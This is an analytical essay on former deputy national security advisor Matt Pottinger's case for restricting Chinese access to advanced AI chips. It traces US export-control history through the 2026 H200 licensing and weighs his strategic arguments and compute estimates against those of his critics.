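# Matt Pottinger's case for tight AI chip export controls against China

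## Who Matt Pottinger is and how the chip controls came about

Matt Pottinger is an American former journalist and Marine Corps officer who served as US deputy national security advisor from September 2019 to January 2021. He argues that the United States should keep China from getting advanced AI chips, the processors built for training and running large AI models. He wants to do this through export controls, which forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government license. Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that China's lack of these chips and its inability to make them at scale are the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI.

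Pottinger has a degree in Chinese studies and speaks Mandarin. He reported for Reuters from 1998 to 2001 and then for the Wall Street Journal until 2005, and spent seven years covering China. Police there arrested him, and a man he took for a government thug punched him in a Beijing Starbucks. He later said that by 2004 he doubted China would ever converge with the liberal order, and expected its ruling party to shape the world on its own terms once it was strong enough. He joined the Marines in 2005 as an intelligence officer and served in Iraq and Afghanistan.

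In 2017 Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's first national security advisor, made Pottinger Asia director of the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The two had worked together in Afghanistan. Pottinger stayed on under Trump's next two national security advisors and became deputy national security advisor under the fourth. He resigned on the afternoon of January 6, 2021, in response to the attack on the US Capitol. He now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and is a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, both policy research organizations. He is also chief executive of Garnaut Global, a firm that advises clients on geopolitics, so he has a business interest in the subject as well as a policy one.

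### Why AI depends on a few suppliers

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, and nearly all of that work is multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an advanced AI chip does thousands and draws on fast memory right beside it. Developers wire tens of thousands of these chips together for a single training run. Running the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic for every request.

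Compute usually means the total processing power available for both jobs. A developer limited to weaker chips can still do this work by buying more of them, if enough are available, but it will need more electricity and cabling and lose time passing data between chips. The effect of a chip control therefore depends on both the quantity and the quality of the chips a rival can get, and it mainly slows the rival rather than stopping it.

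Very few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia and, well behind it, AMD design the leading chips in the United States but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. TSMC needs chipmaking equipment, above all for lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Japanese and American firms make many of the other tools. McGuire (2025), a former US official who worked on AI policy, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that control of this equipment is Washington's most decisive leverage in its technology contest with China, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines.

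A government can therefore restrict the sale of finished chips, the sale of chipmaking equipment, or remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data center abroad. Pottinger wants all of these closed, and speaks of the loopholes through which China can "make, buy, or rent" computing power. A Chinese company that cannot buy foreign chips has more reason to rent them or to pay for Chinese-made ones. Controls designed around shipments don't easily cover renting, because a developer in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without any chips entering China. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration put new restrictions on overseas data centers, which PBS News covered in *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026).

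### The restrictions of 2018 to 2020

The United States first used diplomacy to restrict China's access to the most advanced lithography. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, and US officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. Charles Kupperman, then deputy national security advisor, raised it with Dutch officials when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. The license had lapsed a few weeks earlier. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine.

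In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, put the telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing Huawei's alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. US firms need a license to supply foreign organizations on that list. The listing left a large gap because Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, and chips made there mostly did not count as US exports.

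BIS closed the gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. On May 15, it applied the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so on August 17 BIS widened the rule to cover almost any chip made with US technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC, which could not run its factories without American tools, stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. This step mattered most for later policy because it showed that Washington could cut off a Chinese company from chips that no American firm had designed, made or sold.

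On December 18, 2020, BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List, citing its ties to the Chinese military. By default, BIS would deny licenses only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of the 10-nanometer generation or finer (a smaller number means denser circuits), and it would review other applications case by case. But much of the equipment used to make older chips can also make newer ones, and SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips for Huawei by 2023.

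Suppliers could still sell to listed companies if BIS granted them a license. According to figures congressional Republicans released in October 2021, BIS approved licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and $42 billion for SMIC's between November 2020 and April 2021, under both the Trump and Biden administrations.

Pottinger's own part in these controls is less clear. He is known to have had a large part in drafting the administration's Indo-Pacific strategy, which called for working with allies to keep military and strategic technology from China. In January 2020 he also led the US delegation that went to London to argue against letting Huawei into Britain's 5G networks. Neither of these was a chip control. BIS issued the Huawei and SMIC rules, and the official known to have raised the ASML sale at the White House was Kupperman, whom Pottinger replaced two months later.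 Pottinger was Asia director when BIS listed Huawei, and deputy national security advisor during the 2020 rule changes and the SMIC listing. The National Security Council coordinates such decisions between departments, so as its senior China specialist he very likely had some influence on them, but that is an inference from his post. Pottinger credits Trump with the first-term controls.

### Chip policy from 2022 to January 2026

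Under President Biden, BIS went from restricting sales to named companies to restricting a class of chips for all of China. Its rule of October 7, 2022 covered any chip that exceeded a set level of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from supporting such production in China without a license. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that kept the processing power but slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, which made them legal to sell to China.

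BIS dropped the link-speed test on October 17, 2023. Its main measure since then has been "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, but it had very fast memory, which matters a lot for inference and which BIS did not measure. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own equipment controls in 2023.

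The second Trump administration tightened the chip controls and then reversed itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license for China, in effect a ban. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Pottinger opposed the sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

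On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession, since the H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure, more than six times the H20's score and over three times the 2023 threshold. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. Using a tariff avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

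BIS wrote the decision into its regulations on January 13, 2026. It now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that score below 21,000 and fall under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 chip scores about 36,000, does not. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller supplies to US customers. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, according to the BIS statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). At a congressional hearing on January 14, Pottinger called the sale a "wrong path", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

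### How many H200s reached China

Tens of thousands of H200s had probably entered mainland China by November 2026, a small fraction of what Washington had approved. Beijing was the main obstacle after the January rule.

Almost no chips were shipped in the first half of the year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). That same month, Chinese officials indicated that they would allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without changing Beijing's self-reliance policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology.

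By mid-August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. To protect demand for Chinese chips, Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. It told companies they could ship to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime.

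AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people as saying that about 600,000 H200s had accumulated in Hong Kong by early November. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also come in through intermediaries. According to a July estimate, China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and officials wanted companies to use the chips for training and to run their models on Chinese processors. Demand was plainly not the constraint, since by the end of October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

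American approvals were far larger. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records on November 19. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Those totals cover both companies, so they are not a count of H200s.

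Nvidia's reported sales fit the low estimate of deliveries better than the stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, its interim chief executive Colette Kress said in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, that is about 70,000 to 95,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would be worth at least $15 billion, and sales in other quarters can't easily account for the difference because exports were still minimal in mid-July. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales to buyers outside China or not yet booked them, or the unnamed sources may have been wrong. Nvidia's figure deserves more weight than theirs because the company gave it to investors on an earnings call.

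On the same November 17 call, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

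## His view of the contest with Beijing and the defense of Taiwan

Pottinger opposes selling China even a limited number of advanced AI chips because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party is trying to displace the United States and build a world order friendly to dictatorships. He expects the party to use any key technology it can buy for that purpose. If he is right, selling China such technology means arming an adversary. He set out this view of the party in testimony to Congress in 2023, and in an essay and a book published in 2024.

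### The party's aims

Pottinger testified on February 28, 2023, at the first hearing of a new House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written *Congressional Testimony* (2023), he said that China's leaders tell foreigners one thing and party members another, and that the messages to members are the ones to believe. Most of his examples came from Xi Jinping, China's leader. In a January 2013 speech that the party kept secret for six years, Xi told senior officials that capitalism would inevitably perish and socialism would triumph. That April, the party directed officials to stamp out Western ideas such as constitutional democracy and independent journalism. One internal textbook for senior military officers describes the United States as declining, and another internal textbook quotes Xi as calling the struggle with Western countries "irreconcilable".

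Statements like these are good evidence that Xi regards the West as hostile, since he was instructing the people who carry out his policies, but they are weaker evidence of his plans. In the 2013 speech Xi also called the end of capitalism "a long historical process", and such ideological talk helps keep party members loyal. Pottinger granted that Beijing's ambitions might exceed what it can achieve.

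Scholars still disagree about those ambitions. In *What Does China Want?*, a 2025 article in the journal International Security, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan disputed that China wants to displace the United States, based partly on how often certain terms appear in Chinese official writing. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall replied that counting words misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it criticizes the United States, according to ChinaMed (2026). Their objection favors close reading like Pottinger's, although a close reader can also pick quotations that suit his argument.

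The party's aims matter for trade because it has power over Chinese companies. Pottinger told the committee that while officials were reassuring foreign executives at Davos, Xi was ordering the party to strengthen its leadership of economic work. If the party can direct private companies, the state can obtain technology sold to any of them.

He also said that the party intimidates people of Chinese descent in the United States through online attacks, threats to relatives in China and visits from security agents, and that it covertly interferes in foreign elections. He thought the United States was losing this "information warfare" and asked Congress to keep "Beijing's platforms" from manipulating American debate.

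The written testimony does not mention TikTok, but Pottinger discussed the app a year later in an essay with Mike Gallagher, the Republican who had chaired the hearing. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party controls TikTok's algorithms and used the app to spread anti-American propaganda after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. They also cited a US intelligence report that accounts run by Chinese propaganda outfits had reportedly targeted candidates from both parties in the 2022 midterm elections. Propagandists can open accounts on any platform, so the report doesn't show that Beijing steered what TikTok's algorithm promoted.

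Pottinger's other requests to the committee were fairly conventional. He wanted Congress to protect Chinese Americans from both bigotry and the Chinese Communist Party, keep high-level channels to Beijing open so that Xi would not miscalculate, and expand the defense industry. He also asked for strict limits on China's access to technology, capital and data that the United States and its allies control. He called the overall policy "constrainment", meaning that Washington should accept that the two economies depend on each other and shift that dependence in its favor.

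Pottinger's earlier comments on chips are surprising given his later position. China imported hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, and he wanted Washington to sustain that dependence. In the October 2022 controls, he most valued the limits on chipmaking equipment and skilled American labor. He compared chips to oil, saying that the United States should not cut off China's supply but should stop China from becoming OPEC, the cartel of oil producers.

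This is close to the dependence argument that supporters of AI chip sales now make, which says that selling China US chips keeps its developers tied to US technology and weakens Chinese chipmakers. Pottinger rejects their conclusion. He hasn't flatly contradicted himself, because most of the chips China imports are ordinary ones for phones, cars and machinery, and the 2022 rules he praised already barred the most advanced AI chips. But he needs to explain why dependence is useful for ordinary chips and dangerous for AI chips, and that explanation has to rest on what China could do with AI chips.

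### Managing the contest or winning it

By April 2024 Pottinger wanted to go much further. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), his Foreign Affairs essay with Gallagher, he called for "severing China's access to Western technology", which is hard to reconcile with the interdependence he had accepted a year earlier.

In the essay, Pottinger and Gallagher attacked the Biden administration's policy of "managing competition". They praised Biden's chip controls and his work with Asian allies, but thought he had then put calm relations ahead of results. Five cabinet-level officials visited China between May and August 2023, and Pottinger and Gallagher thought Washington got little in return beyond promises of more talks. They compared this approach to détente, the American attempt in the 1970s to stabilize relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow kept building up its forces and backing revolutions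 abroad. They argued that it changed course only after Ronald Reagan set out to win the Cold War.

They defined victory as China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, by war or other means, and the Chinese people looking for a form of government that does not depend on repression. They said they did not want forcible regime change, subversion or war, but they called a China free of communist dictatorship "the only workable destination". They wanted Washington to hold out for a leader it could deal with, as Reagan eventually dealt with Mikhail Gorbachev.

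Their program had three parts:

- **Arms.** Raise defense spending from about 3% of GDP to 4% or 5%, and put an extra $20 billion a year for five years into a fund for deterring war over Taiwan.
- **Economic leverage.** End the trade status that gives Chinese goods low tariffs, restrict more American investment in China, and use the chip controls as a model for export bans in quantum computing and biotechnology.
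- **Alliances and people.** Sign trade agreements with Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and recruit skilled defense workers from allied countries.

Foreign Affairs printed three replies and a rejoinder in *What Does America Want From China?* (2024). Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's National Security Council, agreed with much of the program. He said the administration was already doing many of the things it proposed and called the deterrence fund "genuinely novel". But he disagreed with the program's goal. He argued that American interests in Asia don't require China to change its political system, and that the end of communist rule might not make China more restrained, since post-communist Russia eventually produced Vladimir Putin.

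Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Obama, thought the strategy would backfire. They wrote in *The Perils of Estrangement* that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen an authoritarian government as to weaken it, because its leaders can appeal to nationalism. They also expected US allies to refuse to follow.

Paul Heer, formerly the top East Asia analyst in US intelligence, rejected Pottinger and Gallagher's diagnosis of Beijing's aims. He thought Beijing was ruthlessly seeking more power but had no wish to impose its system on the world, and that they had read Xi selectively. For example, he suspected a mistranslation of Xi's remark to Putin in March 2023 that the two of them were driving changes unseen in a century. Pottinger and Gallagher checked the recording and found that the Mandarin matched the usual English version.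 Heer's broader argument, that Beijing thinks it is gaining ground despite global disorder rather than because of it, doesn't depend on that remark.

The underlying disagreement is whether any stable end state is possible while the party keeps its present character. Doshi thinks two hostile nuclear powers can live with an intense rivalry indefinitely if each knows the other's goals are limited. Pottinger and Gallagher think a Leninist party sees liberal great powers as a threat to its own rule, so any settlement with it will be temporary.

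The Soviet case is only a limited guide to the contest with China. Doshi pointed out that China's economy is more than 60% the size of America's. Pottinger and Gallagher replied that the CIA had put the Soviet economy at 57% in the 1970s. The better objection is that China is tied into the world economy through trade in a way the Soviet Union never was. Pottinger and Gallagher conceded that reducing dependence on China would be much harder.

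### Whether seeking victory raises the risk of war

Doshi's most serious charge was that Xi would have little reason for restraint if he concluded that the United States wanted to end party rule. Pottinger and Gallagher answered that communist dictatorships become more aggressive when they are comfortable, and less so when they worry about governing at home. They took this argument from Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union.

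Pottinger and Matthew Turpin gave a fuller version in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024), a chapter of the book on Taiwan that Pottinger edited. They rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied wars from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found hardly any that began by accident. On this account, leaders go to war because they expect to win something they can't get peacefully, and usually to win it fast. Most European governments in 1914 predicted a short war, and in 2022 Russian battalions crossed into Ukraine with a few days' rations. It follows that anything that makes Xi less confident of a quick victory makes war less likely, even if it angers him.

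This is a good argument for arming Taiwan but a much weaker one for putting pressure on China's economy and political system, because a leader can be gloomy about his country's future and still think he would win a war today. Pottinger and Turpin acknowledge that anxiety about national decline influenced some leaders in 1914, and that states sometimes attack to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous weapon. If Xi came to believe that American pressure would leave him weaker every year, waiting would look worse to him, whatever he thought of his chances of winning.

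Reagan's record doesn't settle the matter either, because his approach worked once and with a lot of luck. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* noted that it brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983 and needed a partner like Gorbachev, whom Xi despises.

### Deterring an invasion of Taiwan

The Hoover Institution published *The Boiling Moat* in 2024, with contributors from seven democracies. Pottinger told Movroydis in an interview that he and the democracy scholar Larry Diamond had the idea for the book while visiting Taiwan in late 2022. The title refers to the strait between Taiwan and China, and comes from an ancient Chinese adviser who warned against attacking cities defended by "metal ramparts and boiling moats".

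An invading army would have to cross the Taiwan Strait by ship, so Pottinger's plan is to sink the ships. Because China has many missiles for keeping American aircraft carriers away, his opening chapter, *The Stormy Seas of a Major Test* (2024), puts more weight on submarines and on heavy bombers that can fire antiship missiles from a relatively safe distance. Most of these weapons already exist, but there are too few munitions and too little joint planning and rehearsal among the countries that would have to fight. Pottinger thought that acting within 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026, would improve the odds of deterring a war through the end of the decade.

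Each country has different tasks. Taiwan should change its military culture and prepare for both an invasion and harassment short of war. The United States should stockpile missiles, prepare to break a blockade, and include the president in war games, since decisions in the first few hours could determine the outcome. Japan should announce in peacetime that it would almost inevitably have to fight, so that Beijing cannot hope Japan will stay out. Separate chapters set out tasks for Australia and Europe.

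In *Taiwan*, Collins, Erickson and Pottinger (2024) treat the island's chip industry mainly as one of the things at stake. They argue that Beijing would gain from a takeover whether or not the factories survived. If the factories kept running, Beijing would control nearly the whole world supply of the most advanced chips. If they stopped, every country would have to use older chips, and China is on course to be the largest maker of those. China's economy would suffer badly, but they think its leaders might accept that as long as their rivals suffered too.

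Taiwan's defense matters to the export controls because Washington can restrict what TSMC makes for China only while Beijing does not control the factories. But the controls may also weaken one of Beijing's reasons not to attack, since China loses less from the destruction of Taiwan's most advanced chip factories if it cannot buy their chips. This effect is probably small because China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, but it works against the book's purpose.

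Reviewers disagreed mostly about the book's politics and its use of history. The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan's 2024 review, *The Boiling Moat*, recommended the book as urgent reading. The New Yorker's review, *The Taiwan Tangle*, discussed its estimate that a war could kill more than ten thousand Americans in three weeks, but criticized its "simplistic, sloganeering sense of history". The criticism has some merit. Pottinger calls China's forces its "Wehrmacht", and he rejects Vietnam as a precedent in favor of Imperial Japan's conquests in the 1940s. The military plan doesn't depend on either comparison, but the claim that Taiwan's fall would open the way to a new empire does rely on the comparison with Japan.

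### The chip argument without the aim of victory

In April 2025, a day after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, Pottinger and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, published *China and America Aren't Just in a Trade War* (2025) in the Free Press. Its subtitle described a "zero-sum contest for global supremacy". In such a contest every Chinese gain is an American loss, so even a very profitable chip sale would be a mistake. Trump has since moved away from this outlook. By September 2026, with Xi due in Washington later that month, the president seemed much more interested in striking deals, and Weiss saw a chance for a more sensible policy, according to the summary of the Foreign Affairs podcast *What Does China Want?* (2026).

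A reader can reject both the zero-sum view and the aim of victory and still want tight chip controls. Whether or not the party falls, the controls make sense if China is a serious military rival, advanced AI chips would add a lot to its power, and withholding them hurts China more than it hurts the United States. Biden imposed the 2022 controls while pursuing the policy Pottinger attacks, and Doshi listed their later tightening among the administration's achievements. *Why Trying to 'Defeat' the Chinese Communist Party Could Backfire*, in The National Interest, also criticizes the victory essay but calls for Washington to work harder at staying dominant over China.

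Heer's objection would weaken the case for chip controls more. If Beijing mostly wants stability and would accept coexistence, then denying it chips adds less to safety while sacrificing the same trade and goodwill. Weiss and Steinberg take a position in between, favoring "firm, measured steps" against specific harms. That fits a ban on sales to the Chinese military better than one on sales to every company in China.

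The goal of victory matters most for how long the controls should last and whether Washington may bargain with them. A president who wanted a stable rivalry could loosen a chip rule in exchange for something valuable, and tighten it again if Beijing broke its word. Pottinger expects no lasting bargain with Xi, so in his view any loosening strengthens an opponent. Without that expectation, the case for denying China the best chips now is still good, but the case for never trading the controls away, or for extending them to Western technology in general, is much weaker.

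## His argument for keeping advanced AI chips from China

Pottinger's argument against selling China advanced AI chips has four steps:

1. AI will decide which countries lead the world economically and militarily.
2. Compute is the input to AI that China most lacks. It already has good engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity.
3. China cannot soon make enough good chips to close the gap.
4. Selling it chips therefore gives away the main American advantage.

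The claim that AI will decide national power is a forecast that depends heavily on how AI progresses. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A head start of a few months could matter a great deal if self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage, but it would matter much less if the effects come gradually.

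### How the argument developed

The first version of Pottinger's argument was *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal two weeks before Trump's second term began. His co-author, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and competes with Chinese developers. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They expected gains in AI to compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades. They mostly defended existing policy, asking Trump to keep the export controls and to stop Chinese shell companies from using American chips in data centers abroad.

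Pottinger and Liza Tobin criticized Trump's decision to allow H20 sales to China in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, August 2025), writing that the White House was helping Beijing catch up. They rejected the dependence argument and cited evidence that the Chinese military wanted Nvidia's chips. They also warned that making H20s could leave fewer chips for American customers, who already wanted more than Nvidia could supply.

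After Trump approved the much stronger H200 in December, Pottinger wrote *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* in the New York Times with Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's White House adviser on AI. Buchanan and Pottinger (2025) gave figures for China's chip shortage and pointed out that Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Pottinger made his fullest argument in testimony on January 14, 2026. He compared the decision to allow H200 sales to China to selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. That comparison goes too far, since submarine propulsion has one use and most AI chips do commercial work. But he also argued on commercial grounds that Chinese companies with more chips would take business from American AI developers and cloud providers and put hundreds of billions of dollars of investment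 at risk.

### How far behind China's chips are

A country's compute output is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the power of each. Buchanan and Pottinger cited the Trump administration's estimate that China would make 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with more than 10 million in Taiwan, the United States and other democracies. They put China's total output at 1% to 3% of what US companies would produce. In his testimony, Pottinger quoted Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

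These figures are inconsistent. The 200,000 chips are 2% of 10 million, so if each is a fifth as powerful, China's share of compute is only 0.4%. If each is one-seventeenth as powerful, the share is about 0.1%.

The numbers don't match because they measure different things. The ratio of five compares each side's best chip, but Nvidia makes only about half of the 10 million chips, and many of the others are probably weaker than its best. The ratio of seventeen is for 2027, when Huawei will also be making more chips. The 200,000 figure was at the bottom of the range of estimates for 2025. Huawei told customers it had that many units of its main chip to sell and was keeping about 100,000 more for itself and possibly for state projects, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

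The range of 1% to 3% fits McGuire's middle estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he based on company plans. For 2025, he assumed 400,000 chips from Huawei and 4.5 million from Nvidia. Huawei would then have 9% as many chips as Nvidia, each a fifth as powerful, giving it about 2% of Nvidia's total computing power. For 2027, he assumed 2 million chips from Huawei and about 10 million from Nvidia. Huawei would then have 20% as many chips, each one-seventeenth as powerful, giving it a little over 1% of Nvidia's total.

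Huawei turned out to make far more chips than Pottinger thought, but his conclusion about production still holds. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip has about half the processing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Measured by total processing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of US output (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

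Much of Huawei's output also depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. If Huawei uses only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had already forecast that SMIC's factories would stop being the bottleneck. So memory limits Huawei more than lithography does in the near term. Lithography should matter more from about 2028, when Epoch AI expects the weakness of each Huawei chip to become the bigger problem.

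Huawei may still do better than these forecasts. In September 2026 it moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, although it admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). McGuire had expected the 960 at the end of 2027, so an early launch would make that year's gap somewhat smaller than seventeenfold. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes that prediction seriously. But China could reach that target mostly with ordinary chips and still be short of advanced ones.

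The production figures contradict Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". He had said the same of chipmaking that autumn, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He was wrong about chips, since Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind. Pottinger answered him with statements from Chinese developers. Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's top AI company within five years, because of its shortage of compute. Developers who want more chips have an incentive to complain about shortages, but their complaints are consistent with the production data.

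The bigger weakness in Pottinger's figures is that they count only chips made in China, while Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent chips abroad. Counting these, Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage in compute will be only six- or sevenfold in 2027. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. Rhodium Group thinks the American advantage would grow to twelvefold if Washington stopped the smuggling, enforced limits on renting and withdrew the H200 licenses. Pottinger is therefore right to worry about loopholes, but a share of 1% to 3% greatly overstates how short of compute Chinese developers are.

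How much the H200 decision helped China depends on how many chips China received. McGuire calculated that 3 million chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so if most of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved were H200s, their combined processing power would have roughly equaled that of Huawei's entire output for 2026. China gained much less because Beijing let so few of them in.

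### Evidence of military use

Pottinger's testimony lists about ten military uses for the chips, from nuclear weapons to electronic warfare, but gives no examples. His evidence is in the earlier essays, and its quality varies a lot.

Business Insider reviewed procurement records in which the People's Liberation Army, China's military, tried to buy Nvidia chips for several weapons systems, including robotic dogs. The records are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that anyone delivered the chips or that the weapons worked. Feith cites a report that comes closer to showing delivery. According to Reuters, two Chinese universities with close military ties, both on the Entity List, bought servers from the American company Super Micro.

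Pottinger and Tobin also cited Cadence Design Systems, an American company that pleaded guilty in July 2025 to violating export controls. They wrote that the Chinese military got Cadence's technology through a sanctioned entity and used it to help simulate hypersonic missiles. The guilty plea is solid evidence that restricted American technology gets past the controls, but Cadence sells chip design software rather than AI chips.

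Buchanan and Pottinger's most serious claim is hard to check. They wrote that the Trump White House had reportedly concluded that Alibaba supports Chinese military operations, including some against US targets. Alibaba denies this. Buchanan and Pottinger also relied on press reports for their claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, helps China's military and intelligence services.

Pottinger's weakest evidence is a Chinese military video of a robot dog firing a rifle. The video shows what the military wants, but not whose chips are in the robot, and a robot that size doesn't carry data center chips.

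China's military very likely wants American AI chips and gets some of them. It is less clear whether the controls deprive it of much. A weapons program might need only a few thousand chips, which smugglers can supply. The controls are more likely to hold back military uses that need the most advanced models, such as finding flaws in an enemy's computer networks, because developing those models takes tens of thousands of chips.

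### Two readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the leading American ones and, according to the company, cost far less to train. Both supporters and critics of the chip controls have cited it as evidence for their views.

Pottinger and Tobin called H20s "instrumental" in DeepSeek's model. They noted that the company's chief executive had named the chip bans as its biggest challenge. His statement is useful evidence, since a company rarely gains by advertising a weakness. The claim about H20s is doubtful, at least for training. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for China that is much faster at training than the H20.

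Critics think DeepSeek's efficiency shows that the controls fail, or even backfire by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls will not stop China from innovating in the longer term. Huang said that American export policy had "already largely backfired", according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* in Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access.

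Running a finished model on Huawei chips is much easier than training a new one on them. Buchanan and Pottinger cited reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. More efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, because American developers can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on larger clusters.

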